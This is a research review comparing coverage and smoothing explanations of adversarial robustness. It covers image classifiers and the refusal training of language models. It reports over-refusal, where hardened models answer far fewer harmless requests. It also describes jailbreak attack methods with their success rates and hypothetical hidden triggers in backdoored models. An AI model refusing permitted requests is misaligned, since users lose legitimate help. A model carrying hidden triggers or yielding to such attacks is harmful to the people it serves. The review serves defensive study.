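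One comparison suggests that smoothing alone may not be enough either. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network against the worst small change to its weights instead of its inputs. With standard training, 64.3% of successful attacks at ε = 1/255 barely changed the other networks' outputs, and sharpness-aware minimisation cut this share to 27.8%. But the average alteration needed to change a shared pattern stayed at 0.013 per colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1), while adversarial training raised it to 0.051. Flattening the loss over the weights removed many flaws specific to one network but left the fragile shared patterns in place. Flatness over weights differs from flatness over inputs, so this is only weak evidence against the smoothing explanation.

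### How an adversary changes the weights

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a problem in which the change of features can be calculated. Two classes form bell-shaped clouds centred at μ and −μ. Consider a direction in which the spread of the data is independent of the other directions, with class mean m and variance s. Standard training gives this direction a weight of m/s. Against a Euclidean adversary that isn't too strong, robust training still finds the true mean but replaces s with approximately

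$$s_r=\frac{s}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda}+\frac{s^2}{4}}$$

where 1/λ grows from zero as ε grows.

Suppose a coarse direction has mean m = 1 and variance s = 1, and a fine one has m = 0.1 and s = 0.01. The two are equally informative because the class mean is one standard deviation from zero in both. Standard training gives them weights of 1 and 10, so a shift of 0.1 in the fine direction changes the score by 1. Adversarial training with 1/λ = 0.1 gives them weights of 0.84 and 0.73, and the same shift changes the score by 0.07.

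In this model, relying less on a non-robust feature is the same as having a gentler slope in its direction, so the feature account is compatible with the smoothing explanation. It adds that the slope falls most in the directions where the data vary least, which a single Lipschitz constant would not show.

### Feature purification

A network with hidden layers can also change its features. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) studied inputs that each combine a few patterns from a large dictionary, a common model of images and sound. They proved that standard training of a network with one hidden layer gives each unit a useful pattern plus a faint "dense mixture" of nearly all the others. The mixture builds up because every gradient step adds a little of the average correlation between inputs and labels.

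The mixture hardly affects a unit's response to natural inputs, because each input contains few patterns. For example, a unit might have an unwanted weight of 0.002 on each pattern in a dictionary of 10,000. If a natural input contains 25 of these patterns, each with strength 0.2 and a random sign, their unwanted effects mostly cancel and move the unit by about 0.002. An adversary can instead add a tiny amount of all 10,000 patterns, with signs that match the weights so that the effects add up. A change of length 0.5 then moves the unit by 0.1, fifty times as much.

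Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, for this kind of data, standard training leaves robust accuracy near zero even with unlimited training examples and weight decay. Adversarial training removes the mixtures and makes the network almost perfectly robust, even if it uses a one-step attack. They also proved that linear classifiers and low-degree polynomials can't be robust on the same problem, because they can't set small signals to zero. Setting small signals to zero resembles the pixel thresholds that probably protect MNIST networks, and the failure of these simpler models fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that robustness takes more capacity.

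They looked for the same change in AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. They gave each network standard training, then adversarial training, and compared each unit's weights before and after the adversarial phase. Most units' weights pointed in nearly the same direction as before, even though ResNet-34's robust accuracy rose from 0% to more than 42%. Adversarial training seems to have mostly cleaned up existing features. But it started from the already trained weights, so some similarity is unsurprising, and networks trained adversarially from the beginning might learn different features.

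Feature purification is compatible with both main explanations. If it is right, sampling gaps can't cause all adversarial examples, since unlimited natural data don't help. Adversarial training could still fill gaps in regions outside the natural distribution, because natural inputs never contain thousands of faint patterns at once and adversarial training supplies labelled inputs that do. Removing the mixture also smooths the network's output by making it change more slowly in that direction.

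### Superposition

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by making features share units. The features can't all point in independent directions, so each one slightly activates others. This does little harm if only a few are active at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) suggests that adversarial attacks exploit this overlap by slightly activating many features whose small effects on one target add up.

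Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks on data in which features were active with different frequencies. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. Conversely, adversarial training reduced the number of features per hidden unit. In one pair of networks they compared closely, features overlapped about twice as much without adversarial training.

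Vulnerability did not always track superposition. It dropped for a while when features began to share a dimension in opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their number.

The evidence from a real image network is less direct. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in one, so the experiment on ResNet-18 tested only whether more robust versions had less of it. Sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a network's activations from a small number of features, had smaller reconstruction errors on the more robust versions. That may mean less superposition, but it could also mean that robust networks keep less information about the image, which would make their activations easier to reconstruct.

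They also found that PGD increased the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351. This fits the idea that attacks combine many small effects, although an attack could activate extra features without needing them to overlap.

Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. If they are right, superposition would explain why networks have steep slopes in directions that combine many features, and why natural data don't correct them. Adversarial training would still have to reduce the overlap between features, either by using inputs that expose it or by penalising its effects. I would treat superposition as a possible mechanism for the smoothing explanation, though there is good causal evidence for it only in toy networks.

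### How much of image space a class takes up

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all inputs to which a network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. This set includes images that no person would put in the class. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9.

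They measure its dimension mainly with the participation ratio:

$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where the λⱼ are the variances of the samples along their principal components. If the samples vary equally in all 3,072 directions, d is 3,072, and if they vary in only one, d is 1.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, d was about 3,060 for each class. Natural images of a class have a dimension of about 10 by the same measure and about 20 by one based on distances between neighbouring images. On ImageNet, a standard network's classes had more than 130,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images.

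They argue that a region with so many dimensions passes close to every image, so an attack never has to move an image far. In a simplified calculation, the squared distance from a random point to an ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. The distance shrinks as the argument predicts, but it is still too large, because a squared distance of 50 is a Euclidean distance of about 7, and the usual CIFAR-10 attack can move an image by at most 1.7.

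They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%. As robust accuracy rose, dimension fell, reaching about 250 in the most robust networks, and the distance from random noise to the region increased. A similar pattern held on ImageNet. In a few classes with especially low dimension, samples that began as noise ended up looking like horses, dogs or deer.

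These results show a correlation. Nobody trained a network specifically to lower the dimension and then checked whether it became more robust, and the networks also differ in size, training data and method. The measurement itself could produce part of the pattern, for two reasons:

- **Sampling from noise.** The noise varies in all 3,072 directions, and the search stops as soon as the network is confident enough. If a tiny change is sufficient, as it often is in a non-robust network, the samples keep almost all the variation of the noise.
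- **A fixed threshold.** Robust networks typically give the correct label of a natural image a probability of only 60% to 70%, so reaching 90% takes a larger change than it does in a standard network.

A high dimension may therefore be partly a consequence of vulnerability. But adversarial training also changed how the networks respond to random noise, which lies far outside every perturbation ball used in training. Literal coverage doesn't predict this, because training placed no points near the noise. A network that had become less sensitive in general, or had stopped relying on fine patterns, would behave this way. Dimension is best seen as a description of that wider change, since Salvatore and colleagues don't identify a separate way for training to change the dimension.

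### Alterations on and off the data surface

Natural data are thought to lie on a low-dimensional surface. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that ordinary adversarial examples leave this surface, but that others exist on it. Robustness to on-surface examples was closely related to accuracy on new natural images, and training on them improved that accuracy. For real photographs, the experiments had to use a generative model's approximation of the surface, so the distinction between on-surface and off-surface examples is less certain there.

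In *Explaining the Role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025) use the same distinction to explain why the effects of adversarial training vary between kinds of model. They propose that off-surface training examples improve robustness, while on-surface ones improve accuracy on new data. If a layer's activations lie on a surface with few dimensions, most changes to them will move them off it.

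They found low dimensions in the earlier layers of image models and of language models that generate text one word at a time, but in the later layers of language models that encode a whole text at once. This could explain why adversarial training makes image models robust but somewhat reduces their clean accuracy, while it gives text encoders little robustness and reduces their accuracy only a little. It also suggests altering text encoders at the layer with the lowest dimension. Doing so improved robustness considerably, kept accuracy close to that of standard training, and cut the GPU time for generating adversarial examples by 25% to 33%.

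This account refines the coverage explanation by predicting that points added off the surface where natural data lie improve robustness, while points added among the natural data improve accuracy. It doesn't show that adding these points matters more than smoothing the model's output. Training on an off-surface example also penalises changes in the output along the direction that leads off the surface, so a smoothing penalty aimed at those directions should give much the same benefit.

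## What do language models show?

Adversarial training protects language models against most optimised attacks when it searches around each training prompt, and against reworded requests when it adds more varied prompts. Using only one of these methods leaves a serious weakness. Nobody has measured how smooth the trained models became, so these experiments test the coverage explanation more directly than the smoothing explanation.

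### Perturbing embeddings instead of pixels

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. An attack is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. Adversarial training of such a model aims for a refusal however the attacker words the request, because there is no correct label to preserve.

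Nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, so finding the worst prompt takes a slow search over whole tokens. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, moved the search to the embeddings, where gradient methods work. This took 20 passes through the model per training example, compared with about 2,570 for a token search. They shift the embedding of every token in a harmful request x by at most ε, and choose the shift δ that makes a particular harmful answer ŷ most likely. The model then learns to minimise

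$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)$$

where y is always the refusal "Sorry, I can't do that." The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. A further term trains the model on ordinary conversations, because without it the model may start refusing everything.

Almost none of these shifted embeddings correspond to text. Users can only enter tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and each token has one embedding, so the added points are off-support in a stricter sense than altered photographs. Training on them still helped against attacks written in text. On a 7-billion-parameter model, an attack that rewrites requests succeeded 10% of the time after this training and 40% after training with a token search. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned another model without the shifts, it became no more robust.

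Literal coverage can't explain this, since no attack prompt ever lands on an added point. Smoothing explains it better, and Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a theory that points in that direction. They study a very simple transformer that reads N worked examples of a linear relationship and predicts the next answer. The attacker can move the last M examples by up to ρ each. For a simplified training objective, the error under attack is at most a constant plus a multiple of

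$$\left(1+\frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\right)\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches each direction. A larger ε in training lowers the bound: if the smallest singular value is 1 and the embedding doesn't change, ε = 0.5 lowers it by 6% and ε = 2 lowers it by 94%. The bound is also lower when the embedding stretches all directions about equally, which connects robustness to one part of the model's slope.

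Fu and Wang then trained six real models with an added penalty on uneven stretching. An attack that appends text to the request succeeded less often on Llama-2-7B (15.6%, down from 23.6%) but more often on Vicuna-7B (16.4%, up from 12.6%). Vicuna's answers to ordinary requests became much better, but Fu and Wang had also cut the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which alone could explain that improvement. Changing the strength of the penalty had no consistent effect. These results are weak evidence for smoothing.

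### Refusals that depend on wording

Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that a request's grammar could affect whether their models, and an earlier one trained with a token search, refused it. The earlier model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused blunt harmful requests but answered polite versions of them.

This happened because nearly all the harmful requests in the training set were commands, so the form of a sentence predicted refusal as well as its content did. Polite requests are common in natural language but were missing from the training data, so this is a clear case of a sampling gap. Shifting the embeddings of the blunt requests doesn't fill the gap, because the polite version has different words and a different length.

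### Local search and new prompts

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, built a training method around this problem. They attribute part of a model's robust error to training prompts that represent natural prompts poorly, and the rest to a search around each prompt that fails to find the worst alteration. They argue that earlier methods worked on the search and neglected the prompts.

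Hu and colleagues' method, distributional adversarial training, starts with harmful answers and generates requests that might have led to them. It uses a diffusion language model, which can do this because it can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Diffusion models similarly supplied extra images for classifiers. For each harmful behaviour in the training set, the diffusion model generated 1,000 requests. Hu and colleagues kept the 16 that worked best against the model they wanted to protect, then trained that model on them with embedding shifts.

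They also proved a bound on what the generator's mistakes can cost. Suppose the loss always lies between −B and B, and let τ be the average total variation distance between the generator's requests and natural ones, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two assign to any set of requests. Then

$$|R_{\text{natural}}-R_{\text{generated}}|\le 2B\tau$$

where each R is the average worst-case loss over that kind of request. If τ is 0.1, the two averages differ by at most a tenth of the loss's full range. The bound has limited force here because nobody measured τ. It also applies to everything the generator writes for all natural harmful answers, whereas training used the most effective 16 in 1,000 for a fixed list of behaviours.

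The main experiment trained Llama3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, with each ingredient alone and with both. The table gives attack success rates on 100 harmful requests not in the training set. The last row gives the share of requests the model answered on a test of harmless requests that look dangerous.

| Attack | Untreated | Local perturbations only | Generated prompts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
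| Search for text to append | 39% | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| Rewriting by another language model | 30% | 13% | 13% | 8% |
| Random scrambling of the text | 99% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Many samples from the plain request | 33% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Requests from a diffusion model | 98% | 88% | 23% | 32% |
| Best attack for each request | 100% | 88% | 88% | 36% |
| Harmless requests answered | 66.0% | 46.4% | 53.6% | 46.4% |

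At least one attack succeeded against the untreated model on each of the 100 requests. With either ingredient alone, the model resisted every attack on 12 requests, and with both it did so on 64. If the two gains were additive, the combined model would have resisted every attack on only 24 requests, so the other 40 come from the interaction between the ingredients.

This apparent synergy arises because the best-attack measure counts a request as broken if any attack works. Local perturbations stopped the scrambling attack completely but barely affected the diffusion attack, while generated prompts did roughly the reverse. Stopping only one of these attacks improves the measure little, because the other still works. On individual attacks, the combined model did better than both single-ingredient models only once, by five points, and on three attacks it did slightly worse than the better of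 the two. The two ingredients therefore fix different failures, and there is no sign that either makes the other work better.

The diffusion attack also uses the same kind of generator as the training. Without this attack, judging by the figures in the table, the best-attack success rate would be 13% to 17% for local perturbations alone and 8% to 18% for the combination. The whole advantage over local perturbations, and the whole interaction, therefore depends on one attack. Including it isn't unreasonable, since the training and test sets cover different requests, but reworded requests from a different source would make a better test.

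Results for a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, were similar. The best attack succeeded on 93% of requests after training with local perturbations alone and on 18% after training with both local perturbations and generated prompts. Hu and colleagues did not train a version on generated prompts alone.

### Which new prompts help

Hu and colleagues also varied the number of generated prompts per behaviour. Going from one to 16 cut the success of the diffusion attack from 54% to 22%, an average of eight points for each doubling. Compliance with harmless requests stayed at about 40%. (The main model in the table also had 16 prompts per behaviour but scored 32% on this attack, so the two experiments must have differed in some other way.)

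The kind of prompt mattered more than the number. When Hu and colleagues trained the model on the 16 most effective of the 1,000 prompts, it resisted the diffusion attack on 78% of requests, compared with 39% when they used the 16 least effective, at equal compliance. Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46% resistance. They conclude that training prompts have to come from the region where natural harmful requests are likely. This favours a version of the coverage explanation in which adversarial training fills sampling gaps, and counts against one in which training on any point in an off-support region is enough.

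Difficulty could also explain this result. They ranked prompts by how likely the harmful answer was under the target model, so the lowest-ranked prompts were those the model already handled safely. A model learns little from an example it already gets right, wherever the example lies. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, show that difficulty matters even when the prompts stay the same. They weighted each training example in proportion to exp(L/T), where L is its loss and T controls how strongly the hard examples dominate. With T = 1, if one example has a loss of 3 and three others each have a loss of 1, the first gets 71% of the weight instead of the 25% it would get under equal weighting.

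On Mistral-7B, this reweighting cut the average attack success rate of one embedding-based method from 44.1% to 20.6% without any new prompts. So some of the gap between 39% and 78% may come from how difficult the prompts are. Ranking prompts that are equally hard for the model by how natural they are would separate the effect of naturalness from that of difficulty.

The embedding half of the method is hard to interpret too. Hu and colleagues set the limit on the shift to 10 million, which is effectively no limit, and controlled its size through the number of search steps. The shifted points may therefore lie outside a small ball around each prompt, so the first-order link between adversarial training and a slope penalty may not apply. They also did not measure slopes or curvature before and after training. The local-only and combined runs differed in learning rate, batch size and weight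 on harmless data, so the comparison is less clean than it appears in the table.

### Retesting the combined method

In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) attacked the released models again with their own code. The best attack succeeded on 47% of requests for Llama3-8B, up from the published 36%, and on 44% for Qwen2.5-14B, up from 18%. Nearly all of the increase came from their more effective version of the rewriting attack, which succeeded on 38% and 35% of requests instead of 8% and 0%. The diffusion attack did somewhat worse than in the original paper.

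Other defences for Llama3-8B did much worse in the same test, with best-attack success rates of 96% and 98%. The rewriting attack also succeeded less often against the combined method (38%) than against the other defences (56% and 48%), so the combined method's advantage isn't limited to attacks from the generator it trained on. But Akhondzadeh and colleagues didn't test models with local perturbations alone or generated prompts alone, and the 40-point interaction hasn't been replicated.

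They also trained Llama3-8B to refuse five kinds of text attack, without any embedding shifts. One round cut the best-attack success rate from 100% to 51%, while Hu and colleagues gained only 12 points from generated prompts alone. A wide enough variety of attacks may provide much of the robustness that local perturbations do, as the coverage explanation predicts. However, the test used the same kinds of attack as the training, and the model went from answering 80% of harmless requests to 40%. After three rounds, attacks succeeded on only 2% of requests, but the model answered fewer than 4% of harmless requests.

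A model that refuses everything is perfectly robust and perfectly smooth because its output never changes, so robustness figures for language models mean little without a measure of compliance. Hu and colleagues found that the combined method answered 46.4% of harmless requests, the same share as local perturbations alone, so its extra robustness over that method didn't come from refusing more. Both methods answered fewer harmless requests than the untreated model, which answered 66%.

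### Gaps in the answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The training data can therefore be missing partly written answers as well as prompts. Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave each of the released models harmful requests and sampled 100,000 answers from each model. More than 99% were the same refusal, word for word.

They then forced the models to continue from the opening words of a harmful answer. After eight tokens, the Qwen model no longer refused directly. It seldom gave the harmful answer, but it often stopped early or kept repeating the same token. Training had taught it a single sentence and had given it no direct practice at recovering from a harmful opening.

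Akhondzadeh and colleagues formalised this. Two models could assign the same probabilities everywhere the training loss is computed and differ only after a harmful opening that is absent from training. One could always recover and the other never, yet their losses would be equal. Image classifiers have the same problem with inputs outside every perturbation ball. The formal argument treats every partial answer as independent of the rest, but a real network shares its weights across all of them and may generalise.

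Their own method trains on the partial answers that the model itself produces under attack. At each token, it compares the model's predictions given the attacked request with those of a frozen copy given the plain request, and penalises the difference. This resembles TRADES, which trains a model to give altered inputs the same answer it gives the original. The best attack succeeded on 14% of requests for Qwen and 8% for Llama, though the Qwen model answered only 31% of harmless requests. It recovered from harmful openings more often than Hu and colleagues' model did, but on Llama the two gave harmful continuations about equally often.

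### People as the adversary

In an earlier project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, people searched for the failures. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to detect whether a character is injured in the next sentence of a story. Contractors then wrote examples of injuries that the classifier missed, first by hand and later with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. GPT-3 produced more examples by paraphrasing the handwritten ones.

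The three rounds produced 18,910 training examples. Each replaced an ordinary example, so the total stayed at 166,210 and any improvement had to come from the choice of examples. The time contractors needed to fool the classifier rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. On ordinary stories, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after adversarial training, too few to reveal any improvement.

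Contractors could rewrite the whole passage, so these examples weren't confined to a perturbation ball. The experiment therefore comes closer to pure coverage than embedding training does, though Ziegler and colleagues didn't measure smoothness either. Examples that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, which suggests that the remaining failures were gaps that training had never filled. Researchers on the team also found more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they looked in different ways. Ziegler and colleagues had said the method's success depended on attacks that "sufficiently cover the space of catastrophic inputs", and their attacks evidently didn't.

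### Inputs that nobody can generate

Some dangerous inputs may be impossible to produce during training. Suppose a model behaves well unless its prompt contains the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, but its trainers have no practical way to find them. A more ordinary trigger would be convincing evidence of an event that hasn't happened yet. Adding labelled points can't help if nobody can write the input, and smoothing the model around existing prompts is unlikely to change its behaviour on inputs so far from them.

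Latent adversarial training is a proposed way around this. It alters the activations inside the network instead of the prompt, and *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes its aim as finding weaknesses without the inputs that trigger them. If f is the part of the network before the chosen layer and g is the part after it, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

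The adversary only has to find the change in activations that recognising the prime factors would cause, so it doesn't need to know the factors. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a targeted version, which searches for changes that produce a specific harmful answer and alters activations only at the prompt's token positions.

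There is some evidence that this can work. Xhonneux and colleagues cite experiments by Casper and colleagues in which latent training in some cases made models more likely to forget triggers planted in their training data. Planted triggers are a reasonable stand-in for real ones because the defence doesn't use them, but a real trigger might lie further from anything the model normally computes. The search might not reach the right internal state, or it might be wasted on states that no input could cause.

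Latent training hasn't solved the easier problem of reworded requests. In tests by Hu and colleagues, a Llama3-8B model trained this way withstood 91% of attacks that append text, but the diffusion attack succeeded on 94% of requests. The perturbations used in training started from the activations of a fixed set of prompts, and evidently didn't reach the activations that many ordinary rewordings produce.

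## What experiments would separate coverage from smoothness?

To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to change where the labelled points lie while holding the network's measured smoothness fixed, or change the smoothness while holding the points fixed. Published experiments have come close, but each either didn't measure one of the two or matched it only by chance. The five designs below are proposals, except for any part credited to a named paper.

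### What a decisive test needs

Researchers should say beforehand which result would count against which explanation, because either explanation can be made to fit almost any result afterwards. If extra images raise robust accuracy, a supporter of smoothing can reply that the images made the network smoother. A supporter of coverage can likewise explain a gain from a slope penalty by saying that the penalty had the same effect as extra training points.

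Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, argue that researchers should test a suspected cause by making it worse as well as by removing it. If it is a cause, making it worse should make networks less robust. They compared three image datasets with 11 classes and 1,000 training images per class. Networks were more robust where the classes lay further apart relative to their spread, and less robust when the classes of an artificial dataset overlapped more. Their reasoning is more useful here than their numbers, because they used only the weak one-step attack.

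An experiment that holds smoothness fixed measures only the effect that added training points have by other means. If the points work by flattening the network, they will show no effect once the slope is fixed, even though adding them caused the robustness. Researchers should therefore report the effect of the points both with the slope free to change and with it fixed. The difference is roughly the part of the effect that comes from smoothing.

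### Measuring coverage and smoothness

A standard measure of coverage is the fill distance, which Dölz, Multerer and Palma (2026), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, define for N data points in a region D as

$$h=\sup_{x\in D}\;\min_{i\le N}\, d(x,x_i)$$

Here h is the distance from the worst-covered point in the region D to its nearest data point. If D is the whole pixel space, no feasible number of images changes h much, so it makes more sense to measure the distance from held-out natural images to the training set. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) did something similar with generated images in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, measuring distances in the features of a separate image network. The features should come from a network that isn't part of the experiment, because training would otherwise change the distance measure as well as what it measures.

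For smoothness, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* averages an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant over n test images:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1}{\|x_i-x_i'\|_\infty}$$

The numerator adds up the changes in all the network's outputs, and the denominator is the largest change in any pixel value. A ten-step search for the maximum ratio can miss it, so the estimate may be too low. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes certified upper bounds, and on two small networks these bounds tracked the failure rate under attack. Where both methods are feasible, the true value lies between the estimate and the upper bound.

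The estimate also depends on output scale. One remedy is to divide each network's scores by the constant that gives the lowest loss on unaltered held-out images, which leaves the network's decisions unchanged. Dividing by each image's own score gap would overcorrect. That ratio is close to the margin itself, so matching two networks on it would match their robustness almost by construction.

A single Lipschitz constant can obscure how much a function's output changes at different scales. Dölz and colleagues give the example of tanh(x) between −100 and 100, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but never changes by more than 2. They propose recording the largest output change between any two data points within distance t, for many values of t. For images, the data points have to include altered inputs, because CIFAR-10 images of different classes lie much further apart than the usual ε, and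 comparing only natural images provides little information about what happens inside a perturbation ball.

### Five designs and their predictions

The joint account in the last column is that points and smoothness each contribute something the other doesn't.

| Design | Coverage alone | Smoothing alone | Joint account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial: vary points and slope separately | Points help at every slope, and a gentler slope adds little | A gentler slope helps with any set of points, and points add little at a fixed slope | Both help, possibly more together |
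| Placement: add equal numbers of points in different places | Gains depend on which gap the points fill | Gains follow the fall in slope, wherever the points lie | Place still matters after adjusting for slope |
| Removal: leave a subgroup out of training | Robustness falls inside the gap at equal slope | Robustness falls only if the slope rises there | Robustness falls at equal slope, and further if the slope rises |
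| Slope matching: tune a penalty to the slope of an adversarially trained network | The penalised network stays far less robust | The two are equally robust | The penalty closes part of the difference |
| Failure prediction: add slope to a model that predicts failure from distance | Distance predicts as well as before | Distance no longer predicts failure | Both predict failure |

### Varying points and slope separately

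The smallest factorial has four groups of networks, with few or many points and a steep or gentle slope. If R is robust accuracy, the interaction is

$$(R_{\text{many, gentle}}-R_{\text{few, gentle}})-(R_{\text{many, steep}}-R_{\text{few, steep}})$$

The interaction is zero if the two gains add up. Paknezhad and colleagues ran only part of this design, because their extra points had no labels and so had no effect without the slope penalty. Hu and colleagues' four-way comparison of language models has the right layout, but they did not measure slope. The TASER experiments suggest a negative interaction, since the penalty helped without flips and crops and hurt with them. However, they fixed the penalty's strength, not the slope. The experiments with Lipschitz-1 networks varied the data but kept the same cap on the slope.

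Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, trained a much larger set of 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied eight settings, including the training method and the use of extra images. They studied correlations rather than this interaction, but they released trained networks, so someone could estimate the interaction by measuring slopes on held-out images.

### A worked example with a known boundary

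Synthetic data can show whether the factorial experiment detects each cause when the cause is known. Gilmer and colleagues' concentric spheres had a known density and boundary, but the data covered them evenly, so the following dataset includes a region that is covered worse than the rest.

Each input has 50 coordinates. The first, u, is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The second is sin u + 0.5 for orange points and sin u − 0.5 for blue ones, and the other 48 are always zero. The natural data lie on two parallel waves. Every point is at least 0.35 from a boundary that follows sin u, so a classifier can reach perfect robust accuracy at a Euclidean ε of 0.25.

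If we remove all training points with u between 4 and 6, a network's boundary might plausibly run straight across the gap. That boundary would classify every natural input in the gap correctly, but it would pass within 0.06 of the orange wave, and robust accuracy in the gap would be about 67%. More smoothing can't help, because the boundary there is already straight.

The 48 empty coordinates cause the opposite problem. Weights attached to inputs that are always zero receive no gradient, so standard training without weight decay leaves them at their random starting values. The network then has slopes in directions where the data never vary. Adding more natural points can't remove these slopes, but a penalty can.

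The experiment would run as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 training points for each network. In the "filled" groups, 2,000 of them lie in the gap. In the "empty" groups, all 10,000 lie outside it.
2. Train the networks to output +1 for orange and −1 for blue, which fixes the output scale. Tune a slope penalty until the average local Lipschitz constant at 5,000 held-out points in the gap is about 12 or about 3.
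3. Train 20 networks per group from different random starts.
4. Attack another 5,000 held-out points in the gap with 100 steps of PGD from 20 starting points, and with an attack that uses no gradients. Record clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the distance between the network's boundary and sin u.

Here is a **hypothetical** outcome for robust accuracy in the gap. The 67% comes from the geometry, and the other figures are invented.

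| | Slope about 12 | Slope about 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap empty | 15% | 67% |
| Gap filled | 20% | 98% |

The interaction is (98 − 67) − (20 − 15) = 26 points. If robust accuracy varied between random starts with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the interaction would be about 2.2 points, so 26 would be a clear result. It would be evidence against explaining robustness on this dataset by coverage alone or smoothing alone. Robust accuracy near 98% in the empty group with the gentle slope would instead count against coverage, and similar accuracy in the filled group with the steep slope would count against smoothing.

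As in Hu and colleagues' comparison, the interaction could arise because an attack needs only one way to succeed. Running the attack on the first two coordinates alone, and then on the other 48 alone, would test each way separately.

The example also needs a control in which the two waves run straight between u = 4 and u = 6. Filling the gap should then add nothing at the gentle slope. Only experiments on photographs can show whether photographs resemble the bent version or the straight one.

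### Placing the same number of points in different regions

For photographs, researchers could remove 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that are close together in feature space, train adversarially on the other 45,000, and then add 5,000 labelled images in one of four places:

- **Dense regions:** ordinary samples from a diffusion model.
- **Rare regions:** samples from a diffusion model steered towards low density. Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022), in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, built such a sampler because ordinary sampling rarely reaches these regions.
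- **The sampling gap:** the 5,000 real images that the researchers removed.
- **Off-support regions:** blurry images that no camera would produce.

Gowal and colleagues tried the last kind by fitting a Gaussian to the 5,000 training images of each class and drawing 100,000 images from each. Adversarial training on batches with 80% real images and 20% of these blurry samples raised robust accuracy by 0.93 percentage points. Their best network trained with images from a diffusion model beat the previous record by 8.96 points. The two gains have different baselines, but they suggest that unnatural images help, though much less than natural-looking ones.

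That ranking may not hold in general. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) reports that, on synthetic data with Gaussian classes, unlabelled points from a shifted distribution lowered the error under attack more than unlabelled points from the original distribution at every ε tested.

The four sets would also have to be equally difficult. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) rests on the hypothesis that images near the decision boundary contribute most to robustness. If the images from rare regions lay nearer the boundary, they could improve robustness more than the other sets for that reason alone. Researchers could match the sets on label accuracy and on distance to the boundary of one reference network. The loss should also weight every set equally, since some methods that Xiong and colleagues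 describe give generated images less weight than real ones.

### Removing a subgroup

CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 groups, such as flowers, which include roses and tulips. One network could learn to predict the groups from a training set in which extra images of other flowers replace the tulips. A second network would train on the same number of images, with tulips included. Both would then be tested on adversarially altered images of tulips from the test set.

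The network that never saw tulips will probably misclassify more of them even without an attack, so the comparison should use only tulips that both networks classify correctly, and record the local slope around each one. If the first network is less robust on these images at the same slope and with similar score gaps, neither explanation is sufficient in its simplest form, because coverage would have changed robustness without changing either part of the margin inequality. Smaller score gaps at the same slope would favour coverage, because leaving out tulips would have lowered the network's confidence without making it less smooth. A rise in slope large enough to account for the lost robustness would favour smoothing.

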